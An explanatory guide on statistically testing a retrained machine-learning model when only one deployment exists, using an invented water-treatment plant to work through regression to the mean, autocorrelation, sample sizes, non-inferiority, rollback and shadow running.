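# How to test a model update when there is only one deployment and no randomized comparison between copies

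## Why a single deployment is hard to test

A machine-learning model in daily use goes out of date as conditions change, so its operators occasionally retrain it on newer data. Here, the *old model* is the version in use, and the *new model* is the retrained version proposed to replace it. A company with many users can compare the two with an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to each version over the same weeks and compares the results. This is not possible with a *single deployment*, which is one running system with no comparable copies that could run different versions. For example, a water-treatment plant has one set of chemical pumps controlled by one model, and a national ambulance service may have one dispatch system.

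An updated model that scores well on stored data still needs a live test, because retraining can break things that used to work. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a study of language-processing models, reports that changing only the random seed of a training run can make a model fail on cases its predecessor got right. The smallest such loss in the study was 1.55% of cases, and the share of newly broken cases could exceed the net gain in accuracy. In *MedAdaptAgent* (2026), a study of adapting medical-imaging models to new sites, choosing the candidate that scored highest on a small labeled set led to a harmful replacement in 13 of 52 decisions. Comparing each candidate with the original model first reduced that number to nine.

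### The missing comparison

The effect of an update is *Y*(new) − *Y*(old), where *Y*(new) is the plant's result with the new model in charge and *Y*(old) is the result it would have had over the same days with the old one. We can never observe both results. Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The first is to estimate the average effect over a large population by giving each treatment to some of its members and comparing the group means. An A/B test does this, but it needs many units, and a single deployment is only one. The second is to apply both treatments to the same unit in turn, which requires two assumptions. *Temporal stability* means that the response to the old model does not depend on when it is measured. *Causal transience* means that running the old model first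 does not affect the later response to the new one. Holland's example is a light switch. If the light comes on when someone flicks the switch, hardly anyone would ask for a second room as a control. But if the light had already been flickering by itself, the same observation would be very weak evidence that the switch turned it on. Conditions in plants and hospitals also vary on their own.

### An invented plant

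The worked figures from here on describe an invented water-treatment works, the *example plant*, where a model sets the chemical dose. Every day the staff compute an index of quality and cost, where higher is better. The index varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a lasting change of 5 points is big enough to matter. The plant seriously breaches its safety limits about once in 1,000 days.

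The index also has a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.5. *Autocorrelation* is the tendency of measurements close in time to resemble each other. In the simplest model, each day's departure from normal is half the previous day's plus new random noise. If the index is 20 points below normal one day, it will be, on average, 10 points below the next day and 5 points below the day after that, and the effect will have almost disappeared after a week.

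### Rival explanations for a change

The obvious test is to compare the index before and after installing the new model, but something other than the model may have changed the index. The classic example concerns road deaths in Connecticut. In December 1955 the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their license for at least 30 days. Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the program with the entire 12.3% drop. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross examined other possible explanations for the drop, most of which have a counterpart at the plant.

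The first item on their list is *history*, meaning outside events. A dry year leads to fewer skids, and at the plant it may also make the river water cleaner and improve the index, whichever model is running.

Trends and seasonal changes distort the comparison in a similar way, but more slowly. Suppose new filters were already raising the plant's index by 2 points a month. If a new model lowered the index by 1 point, the index would still rise by 1 point that month, and the model would look like an improvement. Wilder and Zhou (2025) point out in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that an apparent gain from an AI deployment can turn into a loss once an analyst extends the earlier trend past the launch date. They ask researchers who report before-and-after results to show at least the earlier trend and any change in the population served.

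The measuring instrument can change as well. Campbell and Ross cite Prussia, where recorded suicides rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when record keeping passed from the local police to the national civil service. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied a single AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Partway through, a second reviewer joined who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's score rose by 0.48 standard deviations after adjusting for reviewer, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 because the second reviewer's lower scores offset most of the gain. Zhang and Esposito could separate the agent's improvement from the change in reviewers only because the first reviewer had scored every batch. Performance can also change substantially without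 an update. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23% over the study, and most of the drop came between 9 May and 1 June, when there was no production release.

Staff can also affect the result. Operators who know that a new model is running may watch it more closely and correct its doses by hand. The index then reflects both the model and the extra attention, which will probably wear off. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in medicine. Doctors distrust trying one therapy after another on a patient to see what helps, because placebo effects, the wish to please and the natural course of the disease produce both false successes and false failures.

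A significance test does not rule out other causes of a before-and-after change. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, lists nine threats to the validity of such comparisons and notes that significance tests address only one of them, the ordinary instability of the figures. A change can have a very small p-value and still be the result of a very dry summer. Campbell still saw value in before-and-after evidence. A rival explanation counts only if it is plausible, and many can be checked, in this example by looking up the rainfall.

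### Regression to the mean

The decision to update creates one threat to the test, *regression to the mean*. Managers tend to order an update after a bad run, and a bad run is usually partly bad luck. The luck does not last, so the figures would have tended to recover without the update. Campbell illustrates this with any fluctuating series, even pure noise. If you move along the series to a point that is the highest so far, the next point will, on average, be lower.

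In Connecticut, traffic deaths jumped to a record for the decade in 1955, then fell in 1956 by less than half as much. Campbell and Ross thought it plausible that the record had prompted the state's crackdown on speeding, in which case deaths would have been expected to fall even without the crackdown. Campbell still concluded that the policy had done some good, partly because deaths did not rise in any later year of the series. In medicine, *Effect of regression to the mean on decision making in health care* (Morton and Torgerson, 2003) describes women taking drugs for osteoporosis. More than 80% of those who lost bone in the first year gained it in the second on the same treatment. A doctor who had switched their drugs after the first year could easily have credited the new drug with the gain.

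Suppose the managers of the example plant order an update whenever the index averages at least 5 points below normal over a 30-day month. Chance alone produces such a month about one time in nineteen. These months average 6.3 points below normal, and the months after them average less than 0.2 below. So a new model that performs exactly like the old one will seem to raise the index by about 6 points, more than the 5 that matter. A new model that is 5 points worse will still seem to raise it by about 1 point on average.

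Morton and Torgerson caution that regression to the mean is a group phenomenon and that a single outlier may not recover. They are right in principle, but at the plant, a month that was 6.3 points low would be followed by a better one about 98 times in 100 even if the model did not change. *Regression to the mean* (2005) reports that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows.

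Campbell advised administrators to postpone a reform for a year or two if the extreme year could explain away its success. The plant can wait much less time, because its bad days have almost no effect after a week. The staff can discard the month that prompted the order, wait a week and collect a new baseline under the old model. However, waiting for a new baseline keeps a failing model in use longer if the bad run was not due to chance. The staff can instead use the whole previous year as the baseline. One such month lowers that year's average by only about half a point, but a longer baseline reintroduces the effects of trend and season.

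### Noise, false alarms and power

Suppose the staff compare 30 days under the old model with 30 days under the new one, and there was no storm, no trend, and no bad run behind the decision. They can still conclude that the models differ when they do not, which is a *false alarm*, or miss a real difference. The test's *power* is the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size if one exists.

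Suppose the staff accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the days were independent, they could declare a difference whenever the two averages were more than about 5.1 points apart. But bad days come in runs, and at an autocorrelation of 0.5, a 30-day average is only about as reliable as one from 10 or 11 independent days. Two identical models will therefore differ by more than 5.1 points about 24% of the time. To bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, the staff must raise the threshold to about 8.5 points. But if the new model shifts the index by 5 points, the test will then detect the change only about 21% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" after a month at this plant therefore provides almost no information. The staff need more days of data, and the next section gives the formula for how many.

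These figures assume that the behavior of the noise is known. In practice, testers have to model it, and their choice of model can determine whether they find an effect. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers deprived themselves of sleep on scheduled nights and tracked their own blood glucose. The first analysis of the one usable record found an effect with a p-value of 0.023. After the team revised the statistical model, the p-value was 0.66.

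### Two meanings of "cannot be randomized"

Engineers who say that an update cannot be randomized may mean that there are no parallel units to assign, because a single plant runs one model at a time. Or they may mean that they cannot randomize the timing, for example because a regulator has fixed the date or because the old model has a fault and must be replaced that night. People often confuse the two, which matters because a lack of parallel units does not by itself prevent engineers from randomizing the timing.

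Psychologists and doctors who study one patient at a time have for decades randomized when each treatment is given. *Randomized single-case AB phase designs* (Michiels and Onghena, 2018) explains that these studies assign treatments to measurement occasions, which are plentiful even with one patient. Six weeks, three for each model, can be arranged in 20 different orders, and the experimenter picks one at random. If the new model must stay once it is deployed, the experimenter can instead pick the switch date at random from a list of acceptable dates. Either method prevents a run of bad results from determining when the update happens, provided that the list of dates does not begin right after that run.

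Researchers disagree about what else randomizing the schedule achieves. Piccininni and colleagues found some who say it removes the problems of autocorrelation and carryover, and others who say the analysis must still deal with both. (*Carryover* is an effect of one model that lasts into the period when the other is running.) The second view is safer for a plant, because choosing Tuesday's model at random does nothing about the chemicals left in the tank from Monday.

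### Four questions that decide the method

If the new model can run without acting, the staff can feed it live readings and record the doses it would have set while the old model stays in control. This is called *shadow running*. It exposes gross errors at almost no risk, but the staff don't learn how those doses would have affected the water.

If staff can restore the old model within an hour, they can alternate the two models and switch back when something goes wrong. Some updates can't be reversed, for example because staff have learned a new routine around the new model, or because the old model depends on equipment that is about to be scrapped.

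*Does the effect fade quickly?* Daza considers single-person trials suited to conditions with rapid, reversible effects. The sleep study followed each treatment night with two nights of recovery, called a *washout*, before the next period began. A plant whose tanks clear in a day can alternate models every few days. If sediment from a poor dose lingers for a month, each period has to be far longer, and only a handful fit in a year. Periods also have to be longer when a new model's effect builds slowly, because the first days show less than the full effect.

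A 30-day trial gives 30 readings of the daily index, but it is too short to measure the rate of serious breaches. At the example plant, these happen about once in 1,000 days, so the old model has a 97% chance of completing the trial without one. A new model that tripled the breach rate would still have a 91% chance. A month without a breach therefore hardly distinguishes the two models, and any assurance about breaches has to rest mostly on evidence from outside the trial.

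## Deciding beforehand what counts as better and when to stop

A trial on a single plant usually ends with a small difference, a lot of noise and several possible explanations. If the staff wait until then to decide what counts as success, they can find support for whatever they already wanted to do. They should write the criteria down before the new model controls anything.

### The written plan

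The plan for the example plant fits in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | Average daily index of quality and cost |
| Harm measures | Hours with treated water outside a warning band; doses that operators correct by hand; serious breaches |
| Margin | 5 points on the index |
| Length | About 190 days under each model, if each runs in one unbroken period |
| Who decides | The operations manager; the engineer on duty can restore the old model without asking |
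| Return to the old model | Any serious breach, or any day with the index 30 points or more below normal |
| Unclear result | The old model stays |

The staff choose one main outcome because each extra one adds another chance of a false alarm. If they compare ten unrelated measures and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one "difference" between two identical models. The outcome should also be something the plant exists to deliver, not the model's accuracy on stored data. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers and found that mature teams agreed on such a measure with managers or customers before the first deployment. These teams then moved a new version to the next stage only if it improved that measure.

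CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, contains an invented example of such criteria. A company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. Fixing the numbers in advance is right, but the example has no rule for a system that meets two targets and misses the third, and no period for measuring the results.

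The harm measures track problems that the main outcome can miss. The plant's index combines quality and cost, so a new model could raise it by saving chemicals while the water got slightly worse. Serious breaches belong on the list, but they are too rare to compare, because the old model has only about a 17% chance of even one in 190 days. The staff therefore also count milder events, such as hours outside a warning band that is tighter than the legal limit. They need these figures quickly. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions always came at least two weeks late, and a trigger that depended on such feedback would leave a bad model running for at least that long.

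The staff can test any proposed trigger on the old model's records. Suppose they planned to restore the old model whenever the index fell 20 points below normal. If the index follows a bell curve, ordinary noise produces about four such days in every 190, so the rule would interrupt nearly every trial, whether the new model was good or bad. At 30 points, it would interrupt about one in five trials of a model as good as the old one. Adding the breach rule raises that to about one in three. The staff may accept that rate, since they can restore the old model temporarily while they look for the cause. But if they leave the bad days out of the comparison, the new model will look better than it is.

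One engineer in the interviews said that nobody knew how to set the values that trigger an alert, and another ignored most alerts because about 90% needed no immediate action. Testing for a significant difference every day also requires a rule designed for repeated testing, because the risk of a false alarm grows with each test.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, part of a technical standard for government AI, recommends an automatic return to the last stable version after certain predefined critical failures. People analyze all other failures and decide what to do. The plant can divide the work the same way. Someone who did not build the new model should make the final decision, but the engineer on duty at 3 a.m. should be able to restore the old model without first finding that person.

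### Better, not worse, and no difference found

People often confuse three statements that the staff can make about the main outcome. All three depend on the *confidence interval*, a range around the measured difference (new model minus old). A 95% interval will contain the true difference in 95% of trials.

- The new model is *better* if the whole interval lies above zero.
- It is *not worse by more than the margin* if the whole interval lies above −5. Statisticians call this *non-inferiority*.
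- The staff have *found no difference* if the interval includes zero.

Suppose that after 190 days under each model, the index averages 1 point higher with the new one, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to +4.5. The difference is not significant, because the interval includes zero, so the staff have not shown that the new model is better. They have shown that it is not worse by more than 5 points, because the whole interval is above −5. A manager who required evidence of improvement could report this result as a failure, while one who required only that the new model be no more than 5 points worse could report it as a pass. With a margin of 2 points, the same interval would fail the second test too, so the staff should choose the margin before they see the interval.

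Suppose the staff had measured the same 1-point gain after only 30 days under each model. The interval would run from about −7.6 to +9.6 points. They would again find no significant difference, but this time the new model could be 7 points worse.

The choice of rule therefore matters in a short trial. Suppose a new model is 5 points worse than the old one. If the staff approve any model that shows no significant difference after 30 days, they will approve this one about 79% of the time. If they require non-inferiority, they will approve it 2.5% of the time, but they will also approve an equally good model only about 21% of the time. Only a longer trial reduces both the wrong approvals under the first rule and the wrong rejections under the second. Even after 190 days, about one equally good model in five would fail the non-inferiority test, so the plan needs an entry for an unclear result.

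Which statement the staff need depends on the reason for the update. If the old model works well and the only argument for the new one is better performance, they should ask for "better". Non-inferiority makes sense when the new model has some other advantage, for example because the supplier will soon stop supporting the old one. The margin is then the largest drop in performance the plant would accept in exchange for that advantage. People who know how a lost point affects the water have to set it, because no statistical formula can. A model can be reliably worse and still pass, as it would with an interval from −4 to −1, although at this plant it would take almost three years under each model to get an interval that narrow.

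### How many days the comparison needs

The standard calculation starts with independent days. If each model runs for *n* days, the difference between the two averages has a *standard error*, its typical chance variation, of √(2 × variance / *n*). To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the staff declare a difference only when the averages are at least 1.96 standard errors apart. To have 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. So the true difference must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives:

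*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

At the example plant, the variance is 10² = 100 and the difference is 5 points, so the test needs 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 25 = 62.7, or 63 days under each model. For a non-inferiority trial of an equally good model, the staff replace the difference with the margin, here also 5 points, which gives 63 days again. Because the formula squares the margin, halving it to 2.5 points would quadruple the time required, to 251 days under each model.

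But the days at the plant are not independent. The autocorrelation is 0.5, so a day's correlations with the days that follow are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. In a long unbroken period, each day is correlated in the same way with the days before it, so the variance of the average is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 times what it would be for independent days. To compensate, the trial needs three times as many days, or about 190 under each model. In general, if the autocorrelation is *r* and the correlation is multiplied by *r* with each additional day, the multiplier for the trial's length is (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*). At an autocorrelation of 0.8 it would be 9, and each model would need more than a year and a half. The staff should estimate the autocorrelation from the old model's records before they fix the length of the trial.

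If they overlook it and stop after 63 days each, their interval will be much too narrow, and a new model that is 5 points worse will pass the non-inferiority test about 13% of the time instead of 2.5%. If they correct the interval but still stop after 63 days, the test will detect a 5-point difference only about 37% of the time.

Two periods of 190 days take just over a year, so one model might run for most of the winter and the other for most of the summer. The formula accounts only for noise, and adding more days in the same two seasons would not separate the model's effect from the weather's. Alternating the models in shorter periods changes both the number of days needed and how the seasons affect the comparison.

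### Safety limits on a live trial

A longer trial gives a better answer but exposes people for longer to a model that may be worse. A new model that tripled the rate of serious breaches would have about a 43% chance of causing at least one in 190 days, and even then the staff would see too few to notice the higher rate, so they have to limit the possible harm by other means.

They can start with hard limits on the dose that a separate controller enforces regardless of the model's output. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a simple monitor that checks each output and a switch that replaces an invalid one. The replacement can be the output of conventional software, a fixed safe value, or the model's last good output. The last good chemical dose may be fine for ten minutes but dangerous after three hours if a storm has muddied the river.

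The same bounds should apply under both models. Otherwise the trial compares the bounds as well as the models. The staff should also count how often the controller overrides each model, because a model that keeps requesting forbidden doses can still have a good index if the controller corrects it. Bounds can miss small errors, such as a dose that is within the permitted range but slightly too low every day for a month. Tighter bounds would catch more of these errors but leave the model less room to improve, a trade-off that Ashmore and colleagues list as an open problem.

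The plant also needs a *rollback*, which restores the old model, and a *fallback*, which runs the plant without either model, by hand or with conventional automation. A rollback doesn't help if both models depend on the same broken sensor. It can also fail if the new model has altered stored data that the old one reads, which is why the Digital Transformation Agency asks for a rollback strategy that protects data. Five of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed kept an older or simpler model ready.

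Staff at a water utility, for example, have to rehearse restoring the old model and isolating badly treated water. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A rehearsal also shows how long these steps take. Suppose badly treated water takes six hours to reach customers and the sensors detect the problem after two, which leaves four hours to respond. Staff who expect to finish both steps in one hour would think they had three hours to spare. If the first rehearsal takes five hours, the water would reach customers an hour before they finished.

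Some harms remain after a successful rollback. The plant can recover from a week of wasted chemicals, but restoring the old model will not cure anyone who got sick from contaminated water. The staff can let the trial run and learn from the result when the possible losses are reversible, but they have to rely on the bounds and on tests before the trial to guard against permanent ones.

The people who bear these risks often have no choice. Households can't easily change their water supply, and an unconscious patient can't choose another ambulance service. The AI security standard EN 304 223 (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires operators to tell end users before updating a model. However, it defines end users as employees and consumers who use the AI system, which does not clearly include a household that only drinks the water. Telling households about a trial also doesn't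 mean they have consented to it. Since they can't refuse, someone outside the project should review the plan on their behalf.

### When to rule out a live comparison

Comparing the old and new models in deployment is most clearly unacceptable when a possible harm is severe and permanent, develops faster than staff can respond, and can't be blocked by an independent limit. If one wrong command could release a lethal gas before anyone could intervene, no margin or trial length would make the comparison acceptable. Probably no model should control such a system, including the old one.

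A comparison is also wrong when the staff already have good evidence that one model is more dangerous, because they would be deliberately running that model for half the trial. They should not start the trial if the new model has failed its earlier tests. If the old model has a dangerous fault, they should take it out of service instead of keeping it as a control.

A trial too short to give an answer, such as 30 days under each model at the example plant, is also hard to justify, because it exposes the public to the new model and the staff learn almost nothing from it.

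After ruling out the comparison, the staff still have to decide whether to update. If the old model is still safe, they can keep it while they collect more evidence from simulations and shadow running. If they have to remove it, they can switch to the new model once and watch closely, or run the plant without a model until a better one is ready.

### What official guidance asks of updates

CISA and its partners wrote their December 2025 guidance for *operational technology*, the equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. They advise operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic non-production systems with real hardware connected, and only then in production. They also ask operators to keep validating models in simulation before deployment, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. They recommend limiting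 AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and operators have to choose the thresholds themselves.

The most direct advice on replacing a model is in the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an older guide to which CISA refers its readers. It recommends that operators fully evaluate a new version and redeploy only if accuracy, performance and security are all within acceptable limits. A plant would set its own margin for those limits. The guide also recommends that operators be able to return quickly to the last known good state if the new version causes problems.

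The ETSI standard uses firmer language, though it covers security rather than plant performance. Operators who follow it must test a system before deploying it, repeat the evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and create and test a recovery plan. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, adds that operators should treat a major update as a significant system change and reassess the system's security.

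The Digital Transformation Agency recommends shifting traffic gradually from the old deployment to the new one, which is impossible with a single set of pumps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and others on AI systems that act on their own, describes a gradual rollout that suits a single plant better. Operators start the system with narrow permissions, then extend them as evaluations succeed or withdraw them after failures. The example plant could let the new model recommend doses at first, then make small adjustments, and only later take full control.

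Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, announced that the US standards agency NIST was developing more specific guidance, in the form of a profile for critical infrastructure. The profile would cover rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and systems that degrade gracefully in bad conditions.

The EU's AI Act will impose legal duties on high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act does not classify every AI system in these sectors as high-risk, so some operators will not have these duties even then.

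## Testing the new model before it acts

Before the new model controls anything, the staff can give it the same inputs as the old one and compare the outputs. Engineers call this test *replay* when the inputs come from stored records and *shadow running* when they come from the running plant.

With replay, the example plant can run ten years of storms and droughts through both models in an afternoon, while a month of shadow running covers only that month's weather. But stored records often differ from what the models would have seen at the time. A laboratory result dated Monday may not have reached the control room until Wednesday, and someone may have corrected a faulty sensor's readings a week later. A replay that includes such values makes a model look better than it would be in use. The staff also have to leave out any period in either model's training data.

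Shadow running catches faults that replay can miss, such as a sensor feed that drops out at night or a model that takes too long to answer. The engineers should connect the new model so that it cannot send commands to the pumps.

### Why the same cases need less data

Suppose the example plant has a second model, which checks microscope images of river water for toxic algae and answers yes or no. The staff run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images, and the two disagree on 200. A biologist has to examine only those 200 to find out which version is more accurate on the full set. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy.

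With a yes-or-no question, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. If the new model is right on 120 and the old one on 80, the new model gets 40 more images right, a gain of 40 / 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the new model's lead would have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 images. The actual lead is 40 / √200 ≈ 2.8 times that, well above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 points.

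Suppose the staff had instead run the old model on 10,000 images in spring and the new one on another 10,000 in summer, with a biologist checking all 20,000. If each model is right about 90% of the time, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of 0.42 points, so the staff could not distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance. To match the precision of the paired test, they would need about 90,000 images in each period. Even then, they could not tell whether a difference came from the models or the seasons.

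Pairing helps because a blurred image is hard for both models, and its difficulty cancels out when the staff compare them. Graded scores, such as the error in a forecast of tomorrow's river level, benefit in the same way. The number of days needed is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the daily differences / difference²

If each model's score has a variance of 100 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the differences between them have a variance of 2 × 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 20. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 7.84 × 20 / 25 = 6.3 days, which rounds up to 7, instead of 63 days for each model separately. Autocorrelation in the differences lengthens the test by the same multiplier as before, so an autocorrelation of 0.5 increases the test from 7 days to 19.

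The two models can't be compared this way on the plant's own index of quality and cost. Only the old model's doses reach the water during shadow running, so each day has only one index value.

The paired test measures only the difference between the models, so both could still be poor. It also treats the disagreements as independent, although 150 of the 200 might come from a single week of algal bloom, and it counts all errors equally. If most of the 80 images that only the new model got wrong contained toxic algae, and most of the 120 that only it got right were false alarms by the old model, the plant might reasonably keep the old model. The staff should sort the disagreements by type before they look at the total.

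### Labeling only the disagreements

The test above assumes the staff look at the results once. In practice, they will probably look every day and stop as soon as the answer seems clear. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a procedure called DISCERN that allows this. Its intervals are *anytime-valid*, which means their error rate holds however often the staff check the data and whenever they stop.

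The first step needs no labels. If two models disagree on less than 1% of cases, their accuracies differ by less than 1 point. The software therefore tracks an upper bound on the disagreement rate, and the new model passes if that bound falls below the margin. In the algae example, the models disagree on 2% of images, so with a margin of 3 points the biologist would not have to label any of them.

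When the models disagree too often for that, the software picks disagreements at random for labeling. It weights each one by one divided by its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-four chance counts four times. The software can use a second model to make suspicious cases more likely to be selected. If that model flags the wrong cases, the staff waste labels, but the error rate still holds. Nobody may choose a case because its outcome looked bad. If staff label an image because a swimmer got sick, the estimate becomes biased and the guarantee no longer applies.

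Balachandran also proves that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, this method needs (disagreement rate / margin)² labels, while a method that ignores agreement needs disagreement rate / margin². The ratio of the two is the disagreement rate, so the staff save a larger share of the labels when the models disagree on fewer cases.

The experiments replayed stored data as if it were live, using 785 pairs of old and new models. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the 1,672 tests of acceptable updates ended without using any labels. The 163 tests with higher disagreement rates took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for the same statistical method with every case labeled. The procedure raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 tests (98.6%) in which the new model was at least 2 points worse, and in none of the 2,406 tests in which it was no worse.

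Disagreement alone is a poor measure of harm. In the experiments, one simplification of the model's weights that an engineer might think safe changed about 15% of answers and lowered accuracy by 14 points. Storing the weights at lower precision, which has a similar purpose, changed almost no answers.

The guarantee assumes that cases arrive independently under constant conditions, which isn't true of a river. When Balachandran made the conditions drift, the 95% intervals missed the moving average difference in 6.4% of runs with gradual change and 15.9% with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the error rate per window to 0.01% and 6.5%, respectively. A plant that uses the method should restart it at least when the season changes, although each restart discards evidence.

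### When the best candidate only looks better

Retraining often produces many candidates, and engineers usually propose the one with the highest score. That score is too optimistic. Suppose 20 candidates are exactly as good as the old model, and chance shifts each one's measured gain by about half a point. The best of the 20 will appear about 0.9 points better than the old model, on average. Choosing candidates this way led to the harmful replacements in the medical-imaging study described in the first section.

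*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tests a rule for accepting such a candidate. The labeled data are split into three parts. The software picks the best candidate using two parts and scores it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. It pools the scores and randomly resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain could vary. The rule accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least 95% of the resamples. The software then chooses the final candidate using all the data, so that candidate may differ slightly from the ones scored.

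Sunaryono checked the decisions on data that had not been used to make them, and counted a *false improvement* whenever an accepted update did no better on that data than the old model. Under the simple rule of accepting any positive gain, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the collection of datasets. With BRIDGE, the share was at most 1.7%. Under the simple rule, 38% to 64% of accepted updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above 2 points.

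BRIDGE rejects many good updates. On 11 datasets not used to design it, BRIDGE accepted about 25 updates per 100 decisions that really gained more than half a point, while the simple rule accepted about 60. Separating the choice of an update from the test of whether it is better seems to matter more than the details of the method. Reserving a third of the data for one final test gave almost the same share of false improvements on these datasets (1.3%, against 1.1% for BRIDGE), but accepted only about half as many updates as BRIDGE. Either method would be sensible for a single high-stakes deployment where the old model usually works and a bad replacement would do serious harm.

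The medical part of the study used 12 prediction tasks from six sources, including mammography, intensive care and national health surveys. It scored updates by *net benefit*, which here counts one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. Of the updates the simple rule accepted, 20% were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted.

Several facts weaken that result. All the simple rule's false improvements came from two survey programs, and when Sunaryono treated the six sources as the units of analysis, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The result also came from a second attempt, after an earlier run with a different main score had failed its own criterion. The accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 true cases and 197 false alarms. If finding one true case justifies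 up to four false alarms, that is a clear gain, but a clinic that could not handle four times as many referrals would be worse off. Part of the gain also came from correcting an old model whose warning threshold did not suit the task.

### Judging both models on the following week

A test on stored data can favor a new model that suits last month's conditions. Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, instead made the decision wait for data that arrived after retraining. The models forecast whether the price of a cryptocurrency contract would rise, fall or stay about level over the next five minutes. At each scheduled update, the software copied the current model and retrained the copy on the previous 28 days. Both versions then made forecasts for the same following week, while only the old one was in service. The new model replaced it only if its average log loss was lower by at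 least 0.0001. (*Log loss* is a score that heavily penalizes confident wrong forecasts, so lower is better.)

The old model kept learning during the trial, as it would have in normal use. This makes the comparison fairer than one with a frozen copy. A retrained model can easily outperform last month's version of the old model but not the version running today.

Over 48 weeks of historical data, the rule accepted 114 of 528 proposed replacements and rejected the other 414. Its log loss was 0.076% lower than that of a policy that waited the same week and then always installed the new model, and 0.043% lower than that of a policy that never fully retrained. These gains are tiny, and the main benefit was that the operators would have had 78% fewer changes to check and possibly reverse. The 528 decisions are far from independent, since they cover eight cryptocurrencies, two types of contract and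 three random seeds over the same weeks.

A one-week trial was useful but not conclusive. In the later 26 weeks, the model that did better in the trial also did better over the following three weeks in 74% of cases. The rule was most valuable when retraining went badly wrong. In a stress test with an unsuitable type of model, automatic replacement raised the log loss from about 1.07 to more than 12. The rule rejected 236 of 240 proposed replacements and kept the loss at about 1.07.

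### Weather forecasts, where shadow running works best

Weather services routinely run a new version of their forecasting system in parallel with the old one before they switch. Both versions make forecasts from the same observations, and staff later score them against the actual weather. The test is almost ideal because a forecast doesn't change the weather, so the service can measure how good the new version's forecasts are without issuing them.

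Each version of the forecasting system also has to keep its own estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which it normally makes by combining new observations with its own previous short forecast. If the new version started every day from the old version's estimate, the trial would miss any error that builds up over several days. Parallel running therefore means running the whole cycle twice, which takes a lot of computing.

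Even with perfect pairing, small improvements take a long time to confirm. Suppose the difference between the two systems' daily errors has a standard deviation of 5% of the average error, and the new system is 0.5% better. By the formula above, the service needs 7.84 × 5² / 0.5² = 784 daily forecasts, which takes more than two years, or longer if the differences are autocorrelated. Replaying past seasons through both systems can provide many of these forecasts, so the service can use the live parallel run mainly to look for faults that only appear in real operation.

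It still matters which outcome the service uses to score its warnings. A flood warning doesn't change the rainfall, but it does change how many people are in the valley when the river rises. If the service judged its warnings by the number of deaths that followed, a warning that got everyone out in time would look like a false alarm.

### Actions that are missing from the logs

Shadow running reveals much less about the dosing model at the example plant than about a weather forecast, because the dosing model's output changes what happens next. Suppose the new model would have raised the dose at 9 a.m. and the old one did not. At 10 a.m. the new model receives readings from water that the old model treated. Its next dose responds to conditions that might not have occurred if it had been in control. Shadow running can therefore show what the new model would do at each moment, but not what would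 result from a whole day of its decisions.

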